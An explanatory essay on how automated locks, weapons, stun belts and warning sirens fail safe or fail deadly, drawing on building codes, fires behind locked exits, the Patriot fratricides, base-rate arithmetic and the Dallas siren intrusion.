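A lock that opens after fifteen seconds won't contain a patient with dementia who keeps trying the door. Hospitals and care homes therefore use controlled-egress locks, which have no timer and stay shut until staff or an emergency system releases them. The model codes have allowed these since 2009, but only where patients' clinical needs require containment. According to Locksmith Ledger's *Model Code Comparison* on controlled egress, the locks must normally open on a fire alarm and on power loss. Some units are exempt from both requirements, including psychiatric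 and cognitive treatment areas and maternity units with a system to prevent child abduction.

An elevator lobby in an office tower can trap people if the only route to the stairs runs through a locked office. A law firm may lock its door at night to keep strangers out, but a cleaner who steps into the lobby needs a way out if the elevator stops. Greene (2024), in *Decoded Elevator Lobby Exit Access Doors*, explains that the 2024 IBC lets the firm lock the door if the lock opens on a fire alarm and on power loss. The lobby must also have an intercom to a post that is always staffed, and the staff there must be able to unlock the door.

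A manual fire alarm box does not have to unlock the lobby door, because anyone can pull its handle, including someone trying to get into the office without permission. But a person who sees a fire before the detectors do may pull the handle and still find the door locked.

People can always enter the stairs from a floor, but many buildings lock stairwell doors from the stair side so that visitors can't wander between floors. Security Today's *Following the Code* explains that if smoke fills the stairs, the people in them need to get back onto a floor and find another way down. The 2024 IBC requires these doors to unlock when the fire command center sends a signal, the fire alarm goes off or the power fails. Unlocking frees the lever, but the latch still holds the door shut against the fire.

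NFPA 101 is less strict about stairs. It lets owners keep some stair doors locked permanently, as long as no more than four floors separate the doors people can re-enter through and signs show where those doors are. It also allows ordinary key locks on stair doors if the stairs serve four storeys or fewer. So somebody in a smoky stairwell may have to climb or descend several floors to reach a door that opens.

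The last exception is the interlock, a pair of doors with a small space between them, where opening one door locks the other. Laboratories use interlocks to control airflow, and data centers use them to stop intruders from following employees in. The danger is that the second door stays locked if the first fails to close.

The model codes had no general rules for door interlocks until the International Code Council approved some for the 2027 IBC, which calls the space between interlocked doors a control vestibule. NFPA 101 did not adopt a similar proposal, according to iDigHardware (2026). Under the 2027 text, smoke detection, sprinklers or a power failure must switch the interlock off. Each door also needs an override switch that cuts power to its lock directly. The rules cover only groups of fewer than 50 people in a factory or storage area and no more than ten in an office or shop.

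| Exit | On a fire alarm | On power loss | Other ways to open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed egress | Opens at once | Opens at once | Push and wait 15 or 30 seconds |
| Controlled egress in health care | Opens, except in exempt units | Opens, except in exempt units | Staff keys or codes; usually a remote switch |
| Elevator lobby | Opens, though a manual alarm box need not trigger it | Opens | Intercom to a staffed post |
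| Stairwell re-entry (IBC 2024) | Unlocks from the stair side | Unlocks from the stair side | Signal from the fire command center |
| Interlocked doors (IBC 2027) | Interlock switches off | Interlock switches off | Override switch at each door |

If the owner designed the interlock to keep people in for security, the local official can approve moving the override switches elsewhere. This may be reasonable in a place that holds valuables, but it makes the person inside depend on somebody outside.

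### The battery that outlasts the alarm

A lock that releases on power loss protects people only if it loses power. Owners add batteries so that a power cut doesn't unlock every door, and the model building codes do not define "loss of power" or clearly address backup supplies.

NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code, describes how a backup battery can trap people in a fire. If the mains fails, the fire alarm panel switches to a battery meant to last 24 hours, which also powers the magnets that hold the exits shut. After more than a day, the battery may be too low to run the panel but still have enough voltage to hold the magnets. If a fire starts then, the panel can't release the doors, and they stay shut until the battery is nearly flat.

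The 2002 edition of the code required exits connected to the alarm to unlock when the alarm system lost its main power, and did not allow backup power to keep them locked, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Keeping Electric Locks Powered Up*. The 2010 edition allowed the alarm panel's batteries to keep exits locked only if the system guaranteed that they would unlock within ten minutes of the main power failing. iDigHardware's *QQ Battery Back-Up* (2020) quotes the same limit from the 2019 edition. Under this limit, exits can stay locked through a brief power cut but must unlock long before the batteries run down.

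The 2010 edition exempted locks with their own dedicated power supply from the ten-minute limit, as long as they unlocked when that supply lost power. A battery inside the supply can keep the doors locked after the mains power is cut. SecurityInfoWatch's *Grill The Fire Expert* describes an inspection in which an official switched off the mains to the lock's power supply and the doors stayed shut, because the supply had its own standby battery. The alarm panel still had power, so it did not release the doors. The locks would have opened if the official had cut the main power to the panel.

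A Missouri building official who commented on iDigHardware's article wrote that access-control units cut power to devices in stages as the battery weakens, and that in his experience the makers program them to cut the locks last. The card reader and exit sensor may therefore lose power while the magnet still holds the door shut. He allows batteries only if the lock also opens whenever its exit sensor loses power.

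Greene recommends running the locks and the fire alarm from the same backup supply, so that the alarm can still release the doors. This is sensible, but the 24-hour example shows that a shared battery also needs the time limit. A door with a mechanical push bar needs neither precaution, because people inside can still get out even if a battery keeps the outside locked for a week.

Doors can also relock too early. iDigHardware (2010) reports that NFPA 72 requires exits to unlock by the time the alarm sounds and to stay unlocked until someone resets the alarm by hand. A reader of Greene's column recalled a fire chief's memoir of 11 September 2001, in which stairwell doors at the World Trade Center relocked when someone silenced the alarm. The account is second-hand, but the hazard is plausible. Someone may silence an alarm to hear a radio, and that shouldn't lock a door that people are still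 using.

### Fires behind locked or blocked exits

The 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers. Many of them had worked on the ninth floor, where a stairway door was locked. The owners wanted workers to leave by a single exit so that a watchman could check their bags for stolen goods. A jury acquitted the owners of manslaughter after the judge said it could convict them only if they knew the door was locked at the time. Shops that fit delayed-egress locks also want to prevent theft, but their doors open within seconds without a key.

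On 24 June 2024 a fire at the Aricell lithium battery factory in Hwaseong, South Korea, killed 23 workers. It started on the second floor and spread quickly as batteries exploded. Police and labour officials found that workers had to pass through three doors to reach the emergency exit, and that some opened against the direction of escape. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Employment and Police Hold Joint Briefing on Investigation Results* reported that workers had about 37 seconds to get out after the explosion. The company had given them no evacuation training when it hired them.

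The Korea Herald's *Aricell CEO's sentence cut to 4 years in deadly fire case* adds that investigators accused the company of altering its fire compartments without authorisation and failing to install emergency exits. The trial court convicted the chief executive's son, who ran the plant's operations, of failing to provide usable exits. The appeal court acquitted him of that charge because it read the regulations as requiring an emergency exit for each building, not each floor, and the building had one on the first floor. It also found no clear legal definition of an emergency passageway.

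The Korea Times' *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (2026) reports that South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the appeal ruling on 20 October 2026. The chief executive will serve four years and his son seven, the son mainly for professional negligence. Partitions and a temporary wall had stood between the exit and the work area where 21 of the victims were found, and rules about how locks behave when the power fails would not have removed them.

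Under the delayed-egress rules, a 15-second delay would have used up about 40 percent of the 37 seconds, and a 30-second delay about 80 percent. A fire alarm would cancel the delay, but only if it went off before the first worker reached the door, and an exploding battery can spread fire faster than a detector responds. This is a good reason to keep delayed-egress locks out of high-hazard buildings, as the IBC does.

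An electronic lock may have contributed to deaths in a fire in Lucknow, India, in June 2026. The fire killed 15 people, most of them employees of an animation studio. Seth's *Lucknow fire* quotes one survivor who said the power went off and left the office dark, and another who said the fingerprint entry system stopped working. A victim's friend told reporters that the gate locked automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *No way out*. Officials had not confirmed that the lock malfunctioned or delayed anyone. If the friend is right, the lock had no working mechanical handle on the inside, and it either had a battery or needed power to release. The building also had only one staircase, which filled with smoke, so a lock that opened might not have saved everyone.

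People also still die behind exits locked by hand. In October 2026 four workers died in a fire at a Delhi shoe factory where all four gates were allegedly locked, with iron sheets over them. "The guard must have locked the door and left," a survivor told Chand, in *No fire clearance, exits at Delhi shoe factory where blaze killed 4*. An engineer can't set a padlock to open when something fails. It stays locked during a fire alarm or power cut until someone opens it with the key, and at night the person who has the key may have gone home.

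### When opening the doors is the danger

In June 2013, all the cell doors in a maximum-security wing of Miami's Turner Guilford Knight jail slid open at once. Security video obtained by the Miami Herald shows men leaving their cells, apparently armed with homemade knives, and cornering another prisoner, Kenneth Williams. He jumped from the second-floor tier to escape, injuring his ankle and back.

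WTXL's *Security breach investigated at Miami-Dade jail*, an Associated Press report, states that 48 doors were open for less than five minutes. A similar breach on 20 May had led to no violence. The difference may have been that some prisoners were ready the second time, as the video raised suspicions that they knew the doors would open.

The cause of the Dade jail breach is unclear. CBS News' *Security Breach At Dade Jail Blamed On "Human Error"* gives one explanation in its headline, but CBS News' *TGK Security Video Shows Inmate Attack* reports that the corrections director called the incident suspicious and planned to investigate whether officers had a role. The activation could have been mistaken or unauthorised. People can also hack door systems, which is a separate problem from choosing their default state.

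Whatever the cause, the Miami case shows why a jail can't unlock every cell when something fails. Besides the risk of escape, unlocking the cells can expose prisoners to attack, and Williams's locked door had been protecting him from the other prisoners. If every cell had a fail-safe lock, a power cut would open the doors as they opened that night. Releasing cells individually or in small groups would reduce the risk, but takes longer in a fire.

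In a fire, prisons rely on people and on the building itself. Officers unlock cells with keys or from a control room and normally move prisoners to another part of the prison, behind fire-resistant walls, rather than out into the street. Sprinklers and smoke detection give them time to do this. A prison's double doors also differ from a laboratory's. *E61-24 Control Vestibules* (Woestman, Grove and O'Neil, 2024) explains that a control vestibule should let people pass without obstruction, one door at a time, while the prison version, called a sallyport, exists to prevent free passage.

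Secure wards use a similar approach. The IBC requires all clinical staff to carry the keys or codes that release controlled-egress locks. NFPA 101 requires sprinklers throughout the building and either smoke detection throughout the locked space or a staffed post inside it from which the doors can be unlocked remotely.

A door that stays locked during a fire alarm depends on staff being there to open it. Under the International Building Code (IBC), the psychiatric and infant units that may keep their doors locked during an alarm are also exempt from having a remote release switch, so the main way out is for a nurse to unlock the door. This works on a well-staffed ward during the day. At night, if the only nurse on duty has fallen or is helping a patient at the far end, the locked door becomes fail-deadly by accident. Owners who want a door to stay locked during a fire alarm should therefore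 have to show that enough staff will be there at night.

### Does automatic lockdown make people safer?

An automatic lockdown system locks many doors at once when someone presses a panic button or a detector reports a gunshot or a weapon. Schools and offices install these systems to keep an attacker away from people, which is a sound idea when the attacker is still outside the building. Central locking takes seconds and doesn't depend on each teacher hearing a warning and finding a key.

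Automatic locking barely hinders escape if it locks only the outside of the door. Pupils in a locked classroom can still turn the lever and leave. An electromagnetic lock is a poor choice here because it unlocks when the power fails. If a sensor releases it, a child who walks up to the door from inside will unlock it for whoever is waiting in the corridor. An attacker can also exploit the fire alarm, which releases the lock.

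A lock that teachers can work by hand from inside the classroom provides much of the benefit of an automatic one. A traditional classroom lock takes a key on the corridor side, so a teacher has to open the door and reach outside to lock it. According to BHMA, the hardware manufacturers' trade body, the 2027 IBC will require classroom doors that people can lock from inside the room, which earlier editions only permitted. A teacher who locks the door by hand can first look into the corridor and pull in a child who is standing there, whereas an automatic system would lock that child out with the attacker.

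Lockdown is much less useful when the attacker is already inside, as a pupil or employee would be. Locked doors still protect people in other rooms, but in the attacker's own room the lock keeps rescuers out. The IBC has required since 2018 that staff and emergency responders be able to unlock classroom doors from outside with a key or other approved means, and the 2027 edition adds a door with key access on each face of the building. But police who arrive without the key will still be delayed, and an attacker who takes a teacher's key or card can also open the doors.

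False alarms can also cause harm when there is no attacker. If a weapon detector misidentifies a laptop as a gun and locks the building, people in corridors and toilets may be stranded, and an ambulance crew may have to wait at the entrance.

A fire during a lockdown is the hardest case. Locking exits against the people inside would repeat the mistake made in the Triangle factory fire, and it is unnecessary because a lock that only blocks entry keeps an attacker out just as well. Mechanical levers on the inside let people leave, but they still have to decide whether the fire alarm is real or the attacker set it off to draw them into the corridor, and a teacher behind a locked door may have no way to find out. A voice announcement from someone who can see both the cameras and the fire panel would help more than any change to the lock.

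## How often do these systems act by mistake, and why?

A system that guards a quiet place will usually be wrong when it acts, even if its sensor is very accurate, because almost everyone it detects is harmless. The number of mistakes depends as much on how many harmless people pass by as on how good the sensor is. The harm from each mistake depends on how soon something stops the system.

### Why most activations can be wrong

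Suppose an automatic system watches a fence, and one in every 1,000 people it detects is an intruder. It activates for 95% of intruders and 1% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, it will probably activate for the one intruder, but also for about ten of the 999 harmless people. Only about 9% of its activations are therefore correct (0.95 out of 10.94).

The maker could truthfully advertise that this system leaves 99% of harmless people alone, even though ten out of eleven of its activations are mistakes. Anyone deciding whether to connect the system to a gun needs to know the second figure.

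Requiring a second sensor to agree greatly reduces mistaken activations if the two sensors err independently. If the second is as accurate as the first, both will wrongly flag the same harmless person only once in 10,000 detections, and about 90% of activations will be correct. However, the system also fails on demand more often, because a miss by either sensor now prevents activation. The pair misses almost 10% of intruders, compared with 5% for one sensor.

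These percentages depend heavily on the share of intruders among the people detected. In the table, only that share changes, and the error rates stay the same.

| Real intruders among detections | Correct activations, one sensor | Correct activations, two independent sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% |

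At most sites, fewer than one in 1,000 of the people detected are intruders. If a camera at a builder's yard detects 200 people a day and the yard gets one intruder a year, only one detection in 73,000 is an intruder. A single sensor that is wrong about 1% of these people would cause about two false activations a day. Requiring two such sensors to agree would cut this to about seven a year, if their errors are independent. That is tolerable if the system sends a guard to look, but not if it fires a gun.

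*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applies the same arithmetic to armies. If weapons had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces each time they encountered them, they would do so about 100 times in a campaign with a million such encounters. Yet officials who saw that rate in tests might reasonably think the weapon fairly safe.

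People can sometimes allow for the rarity of real attacks by asking whether an alarm makes sense. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right; the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Programmers could write a similar rule into software, but only if they thought of the situation beforehand.

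### When two sensors make the same mistake

The 90% figure holds only if the sensors' mistakes are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Suppose when one sensor wrongly flags a harmless person, the other also does one time in five, instead of one time in a hundred. The share of correct activations then drops from 90% to 31%. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the share is 15%, which is not much better than using one sensor.

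Two heat sensors may both react to a deer. Sensors of different types share fewer mistakes like this, and engineers can make several of them vote, but voting doesn't help when the mistake is about who the person is. A camera and a heat detector may both correctly detect a person at the fence who is a neighbour looking for a lost dog. A third sensor that detects people would only confirm that somebody is there.

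Backup equipment can fail together for similar reasons. In 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators behind flood walls 30 feet high. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power and caused a tsunami, with waves of more than 40 feet that knocked out 12 of the generators.

Human observers can also make the same mistake as one another. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded.

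His three sources were probably not independent, because soldiers twenty hours into a battle who had heard that the enemy was near would be likely to see movement as hostile. Ramos uses the story to argue that humans should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because computers calculate probabilities but do not judge. The incident only partly supports him, since human judgement failed that day, and he accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have helped. It is also a good reason not to treat agreement among observers as proof.

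### Stun belts that went off by accident

A stun belt is an electric shock device that a prisoner wears around the waist, often under clothing during a trial. An officer can set it off by remote control from up to 300 feet away, and nobody can stop the shock once it has started. Amnesty International's *Cruelty in Control?* (1999) describes a 50,000-volt shock near the kidneys that lasts eight seconds, with pain that rises throughout.

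An officer is supposed to decide when to use the stun belt, so it is not automatic. But its record is useful because the manufacturer released figures, and because a person shocked by mistake is as helpless as someone caught by an unattended stunner.

Stun Tech, which claimed to have made about 90% of the stun belts on the market, said that prisoners had worn its belt more than 50,000 times in five years. The company's figures give at least 29 activations, several of them allegedly accidental, or about one activation for every 1,700 times a belt was worn. Amnesty International thought that the number of wearings might be too low and that the number of activations was impossible to establish, because officers might not report what happened inside prisons or during transport.

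Four of the accidents happened in or around court:

- A California defendant named Valdez had chosen to wear a belt so that the jury would not see him in handcuffs and chains. It went off by accident, and he screamed and fell to the floor. According to The New York Review of Books, the prosecutor said he was "out for about a minute" and added, "It was very effective."
- In December 1994 a belt incapacitated Bruce Sons, another California defendant, while he was talking to his lawyer during a break in a hearing, as Amnesty International recorded in a list of incidents.
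- In July 1995 a belt shocked James Filiaggi on the first day of his murder trial in Ohio, apparently because of a malfunction. He sued Stun Tech, saying that the shock had left him too traumatised to take a full part in his trial, and lost.
- In 1996 a belt went off by accident on Michael Allen Wachholtz in Idaho, just before his trial. The sheriff's office stopped using belts because it was "not happy" with them.

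If all four accidents were among the 29 activations, they made up about one in seven activations but happened only once in every 12,500 times someone wore the belt. As with the fence, accidents can be very rare and still account for a large share of the shocks.

The belts went off by accident for more than one reason, and the remedies addressed only some of them. Stun Tech added a plastic guard over the transmitter button for new belts and gave officers more training, which should reduce accidental presses. A competitor, Nova Products, required the officer to press two buttons at once and claimed that its belt had never gone off by accident. None of these measures would prevent an electrical fault in the belt itself. Amnesty International also mentioned a suspicion that stray radio signals could set off belts, which a guard on the transmitter would not prevent.

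Accidents are also hard to count because, as the prosecutor's comment about Valdez suggests, officials may treat a malfunction as a success if they dislike the person who gets hurt. The rules for using the belts also made some mistakes hard to recognise. A form that Gwinnett County in Georgia gave to prisoners listed "any outburst or quick movement" among the grounds for a shock, so an officer who pressed the button by mistake could probably justify it afterwards.

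Judges had less difficulty calling these events accidents. In *People v. Mar* (2002), the California Supreme Court overturned the conviction of James Allen Mar, whose trial judge had made him wear a stun belt while he testified, although his lawyer said Mar was afraid that somebody would push the button. The court found that belts had gone off accidentally in "a troubling number of instances" and told trial judges to consider whether the design was harsher than necessary. It suggested a belt with a weaker first shock and a way to end the shock early.

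A guard on the button makes mistakes less likely but can't prevent them all. An off switch is a sensible addition because it reduces the harm from any mistake, whatever caused it.

### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side. Scharre's account of these incidents shows how equipment, software and people can each contribute to the same shootdown.

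In late March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and would have been a legitimate target. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which lets an aircraft identify itself to radars on its own side, should have caught the mistake but did not work. The battery still needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator trusted the classification and gave it.

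The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed poorly in many training exercises before the failure. Its task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. An Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". The operator's approval was therefore a weak safeguard, because an operator who always agrees with the software does not catch its mistakes.

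After the Tornado incident, crews left their batteries on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. On 2 April a Patriot detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Electromagnetic interference, possibly from other military radars, had probably produced the false track. The operator switched the battery to "ready" so that it could respond. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it would fire at any threat as soon as it was ready, and the operator either did not know this or had forgotten.

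A Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot. Army investigators never established why. The Hornet may simply have been nearby when the missile switched on its own sensor and began searching for a target.

| Cause | Tornado | Hornet |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and surroundings | IFF did not identify the aircraft as friendly | Interference probably produced a false missile track |
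| Software | Classified the aircraft as a radar-seeking missile | Fired automatically when the battery became ready |
| People | The operator accepted the classification and approved the shot | The operator made the battery ready without realising that it would fire |
| Still unexplained | | Why the missile hit the Hornet |

The standby rule was meant to prevent another mistaken shot, but it failed because of how the battery's modes worked together. In automatic mode, with a target already on the screen, arming the battery also fired it. Arming and firing should be separate steps. A warning that read "making the battery ready will fire it now" might have saved the pilot, and adding it would not have required better radar.

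The Patriots fired on targets 11 times during the invasion, so the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of their engagements. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. The error rate is tiny if it is measured against every observation of a friendly aircraft. With 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties, the Defense Science Board estimated that there could have been millions of these observations. The rate per engagement is the fairer measure for a weapon, because a crew that fires needs to know how likely that shot is to be wrong.

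The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, but the pilot evidently did not trust his own side's air defences.

According to Scharre, the Army has since corrected the problems that led to the shootdowns and now trains Patriot operators on similar situations. He also describes a newer American system, C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases. Its software marks off a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, and a person checks every target before the system fires. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person can, while the person can notice a situation the programmers did not expect.

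### Faults that testing doesn't find

The Patriot's "ready" problem came from a design that worked as its programmers intended, in a situation they had not prepared the operators for. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines harm to people as an accident if the weapon hurts someone nobody meant to hurt, or hurts people at a time or place nobody intended. Failure is a broader category that includes events in which nobody is hurt. A weapon can fail by continuing to operate in an altered way, as well as by stopping.

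Ordinary programming errors cause some failures. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Rigorous testing has reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would be harmless. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines and needed teams of engineers to check it.

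Some faults appear only in conditions that nobody tested. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers failed. Everyone involved knew about the date line, but the testers had not checked what the software would do there.

Software that learns from examples is harder to check because its programmers do not write out the rules it follows. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment on image-recognition software that usually identified objects about as well as people did. The software labelled pictures resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with confidence scores above 99.6%. Image recognition has improved since then, so the result is not a measure of current systems, but it shows why a designer shouldn't let a gun fire merely because the confidence score is high. The score comes from the same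 software that made the mistake, so it is not an independent check.

Automatic systems can also make each other's mistakes worse. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost almost 10% of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that a program selling shares unusually quickly had set off other trading programs. Other researchers disputed this explanation, and prosecutors later blamed a London trader for part of the fall. Regulators now halt trading when prices fall too fast. Opposing armies with automatic weapons would have no regulator to halt them, and neither would let the other test its software.

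### The runaway gun

A runaway gun is a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger. The gunner can normally break the ammunition belt or at least point the gun somewhere safe. Common Dreams (2021) describes how Scharre uses this defect to explain the danger of autonomous weapons, which may keep repeating an error with no gunner beside them. This can happen even when every part works, as when an automatic stunner keeps shocking someone who has collapsed inside its zone.

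The argument is mainly about how much damage one mistake can do before someone corrects it, which Scharre calls the weapon's damage potential. It grows with the warhead's power, the amount of ammunition, the rate of fire, the weapon's range and the time until a person can intervene.

He compares weapons that attack radars, supposing that they all have the same fault and mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. A Harpy, the loitering munition described earlier, can search for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one, and its operators can stop launching more. A drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire could fly for 8 to 24 hours and attack wrong targets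 until it ran out of missiles. If the drone needed a person's approval before each attack, the operator could stop it after the first mistake.

An automatic weapon with a lower error rate than a human crew is not necessarily safer, because it may fire more shots per error. In a hypothetical example, a crew makes one wrong decision in 1,000 and notices after one shot, while an automatic gun makes one wrong decision in 5,000 but fires ten shots at innocent people before anyone stops it. The crew fires one wrong shot per 1,000 decisions and the gun fires two. If the gun had a limit that stopped it after two shots, it would fire 0.4 wrong shots per 1,000 decisions and be the safer choice. A buyer should therefore ask for the maximum number of shots the gun can fire before it stops, as well as its accuracy.

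A software fault is a bigger problem when many guns run the same software, because they all have the same fault. Scharre argues that people are more varied, and that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. This is mostly right, but the Patriot case weakens it, because training can also give many people the same fault. Army investigators described a whole community of operators who trusted the system too much, so a crew at another battery might well have approved the shot at the Tornado.

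Many automatic defences have people nearby who can shut them down, so Common Dreams is wrong to say that autonomous weapons lack a safeguard by definition. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that the Patriot crews had physical access to their batteries and could disable them. A software "kill switch" for a distant weapon is less dependable, because it works only if the link is up and the weapon still responds to commands.

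Scharre thinks that a Patriot without a crew could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. The Tornado's misidentification could easily have happened again, since the IFF weakness was widespread, and the radar lock on the F-16 the next day suggests that the danger remained. The interference that led to the Hornet's loss was unusual and probably would not have recurred. The crews stepped in after the Tornado was shot down, which limited the damage, but the Hornet was still shot down while their precaution was in force.

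People can also intervene badly. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched off when the aircraft's airspeed sensors froze. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misunderstood the situation, and their mistakes made it stall and crash into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. UNIDIR warns more generally that automation can leave people with more mental work and a poorer understanding of the situation just when they have to take over. A person supervising a sentry gun that has been inactive for six months is in a similar position.

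A malfunctioning weapon can cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, with comparing a weapon that no longer obeys commands to a "mad guard dog". Nobody can safely go near it, so it closes off an area much as a minefield would, until someone approaches it to switch it off or its battery runs out.

### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and the systems are "tightly coupled", which means that one failure causes the next before anyone has time to think. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

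His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked their water. A repair tag hid the light that would have alerted the operators. The reactor overheated and shut itself down, but its core was still hot and the pressure rose. A safety valve opened to release steam and then stuck open, and the light that should have shown this was also broken. A third of the water in the core escaped.

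At Three Mile Island, the operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the one that had stuck open after two hours and twenty minutes. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and they could not know which to believe. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. Several of the parts that failed, including the valve that stuck open, were there for safety, so adding safety devices also adds things that can go wrong.

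Perrow concluded that society should weigh the worst harm a system could cause against the drawbacks of doing without it. For the most dangerous systems, he wrote, people must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them". UNIDIR applies his theory to autonomous weapons, which it expects to be both complex and tightly coupled.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They found that these organisations have highly trained staff, stay alert to the possibility of failure and learn from near misses. The US Navy's submarine force is a strong example. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the last of these, the USS *Thresher*, sank, the navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that checks the design, materials, construction and testing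 of each submarine.

From the start of the SUBSAFE programme in 1963 until 2003, when an admiral described it to Congress, the navy lost one submarine, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968. The *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE certified, and the admiral said that the programme would probably not have saved it. Submarines changed in other ways over those forty years, so SUBSAFE may not account for the whole improvement, but a fall from one loss every three years to one in forty years is hard to explain without it.

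The submarine record doesn't refute Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable over a long enough time, because no accident-free period could. This is also a weakness of the theory, since it applies equally to a system that fails every week and one that fails every thousand years, and a buyer needs to know how often a system is likely to fail. The navy showed that hard work can greatly reduce the failure rate. Perrow's argument matters most when even one accident would be intolerable.

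Organisations are also bad at estimating their own failure rates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, pointed out that by the managers' figure NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, fewer than 100 flights after *Challenger*, which suggests the engineers were much closer.

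Scharre doubts that every army could copy SUBSAFE for autonomous weapons. Most military units don't work the way the submarine service does, and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. Enemies will also look for faults to exploit, which power stations and airlines don't usually have to worry about.

Systems that act without an operator have a further disadvantage, because organisations become reliable partly by practising and learning from small mistakes. An airline flies every day and its pilots can report a near miss, but a sentry gun may go years without a real target, and nobody may see the times it almost fired. A submarine's crew have a strong reason to insist on good checks, because they could drown if the checks are poor. The owner of a camera that fires paintballs at visitors has no trained crew or inspection programme, and has much less to lose from a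 mistake than the visitor does. Equipment like that needs a built-in limit on its shots, as an automatic stunner does.

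## How can someone trigger or disable them on purpose?

People can attack an automatic system by sending it a false command, deceiving its sensors, or misusing access that its owner gave them. Unlike in an accident such as the Patriot shootdowns, the attacker chooses the time and place, so making a dangerous failure very rare does not protect against someone trying to cause it.

### The Dallas sirens

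At 11:42 p.m. on Friday 7 April 2017, all 156 outdoor warning sirens in Dallas, Texas, went off. The city uses them mainly for tornadoes, and there was no tornado. Staff followed their shutdown procedures but did not silence the sirens until 1:17 a.m. (City of Dallas, *Update on Dallas sirens*, 2017). The alarm led to more than 4,400 calls to 911, many from people who feared an attack (Morris, *Hackers Set Off Emergency Sirens Across Dallas*, 2017). The calls overwhelmed the 911 system, so people with real emergencies may have had to wait.

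Dallas at first blamed hackers for setting off its emergency sirens. Experts then traced the problem to the radio system rather than a computer, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Someone had broadcast the tones that activate the sirens, which responded to those tones no matter who sent them. Campus Safety's *Lack of Encryption Causes Dallas Emergency Siren Hack* reports that city staff had not set the system to use an encrypted signal.

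In a request to the council for repair money, City of Dallas (2017) explained that the intruder's repeated messages defeated every attempt to silence the sirens except shutting down the whole system. A stop command is a weak safeguard if an attacker can immediately send another start command. The shutdown left the city without sirens during tornado season until engineers could restore them.

Dallas added encryption to its warning sirens over the weekend. City of Dallas' *City Manager update on outdoor warning siren system* (2017) also announced a review of other critical systems, including the water supply, 911 and flood warnings. The council agreed to spend up to $100,000 on siren security, and by late May the sirens had "constant encrypted communication", according to CBS News' *Security Upgrades Added To Dallas Emergency Siren System* (2017).

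Officials also asked residents not to call 911 if they heard the sirens, and promised to post information on social media. This protected the phone lines, but anyone who has to check whether a siren is real loses some of the warning time.

According to Polit, investigators concluded that the intruder was local and might have had remote access to the system, but police never arrested anyone. Most accounts describe the intruder as an outsider, which is likely but not certain.

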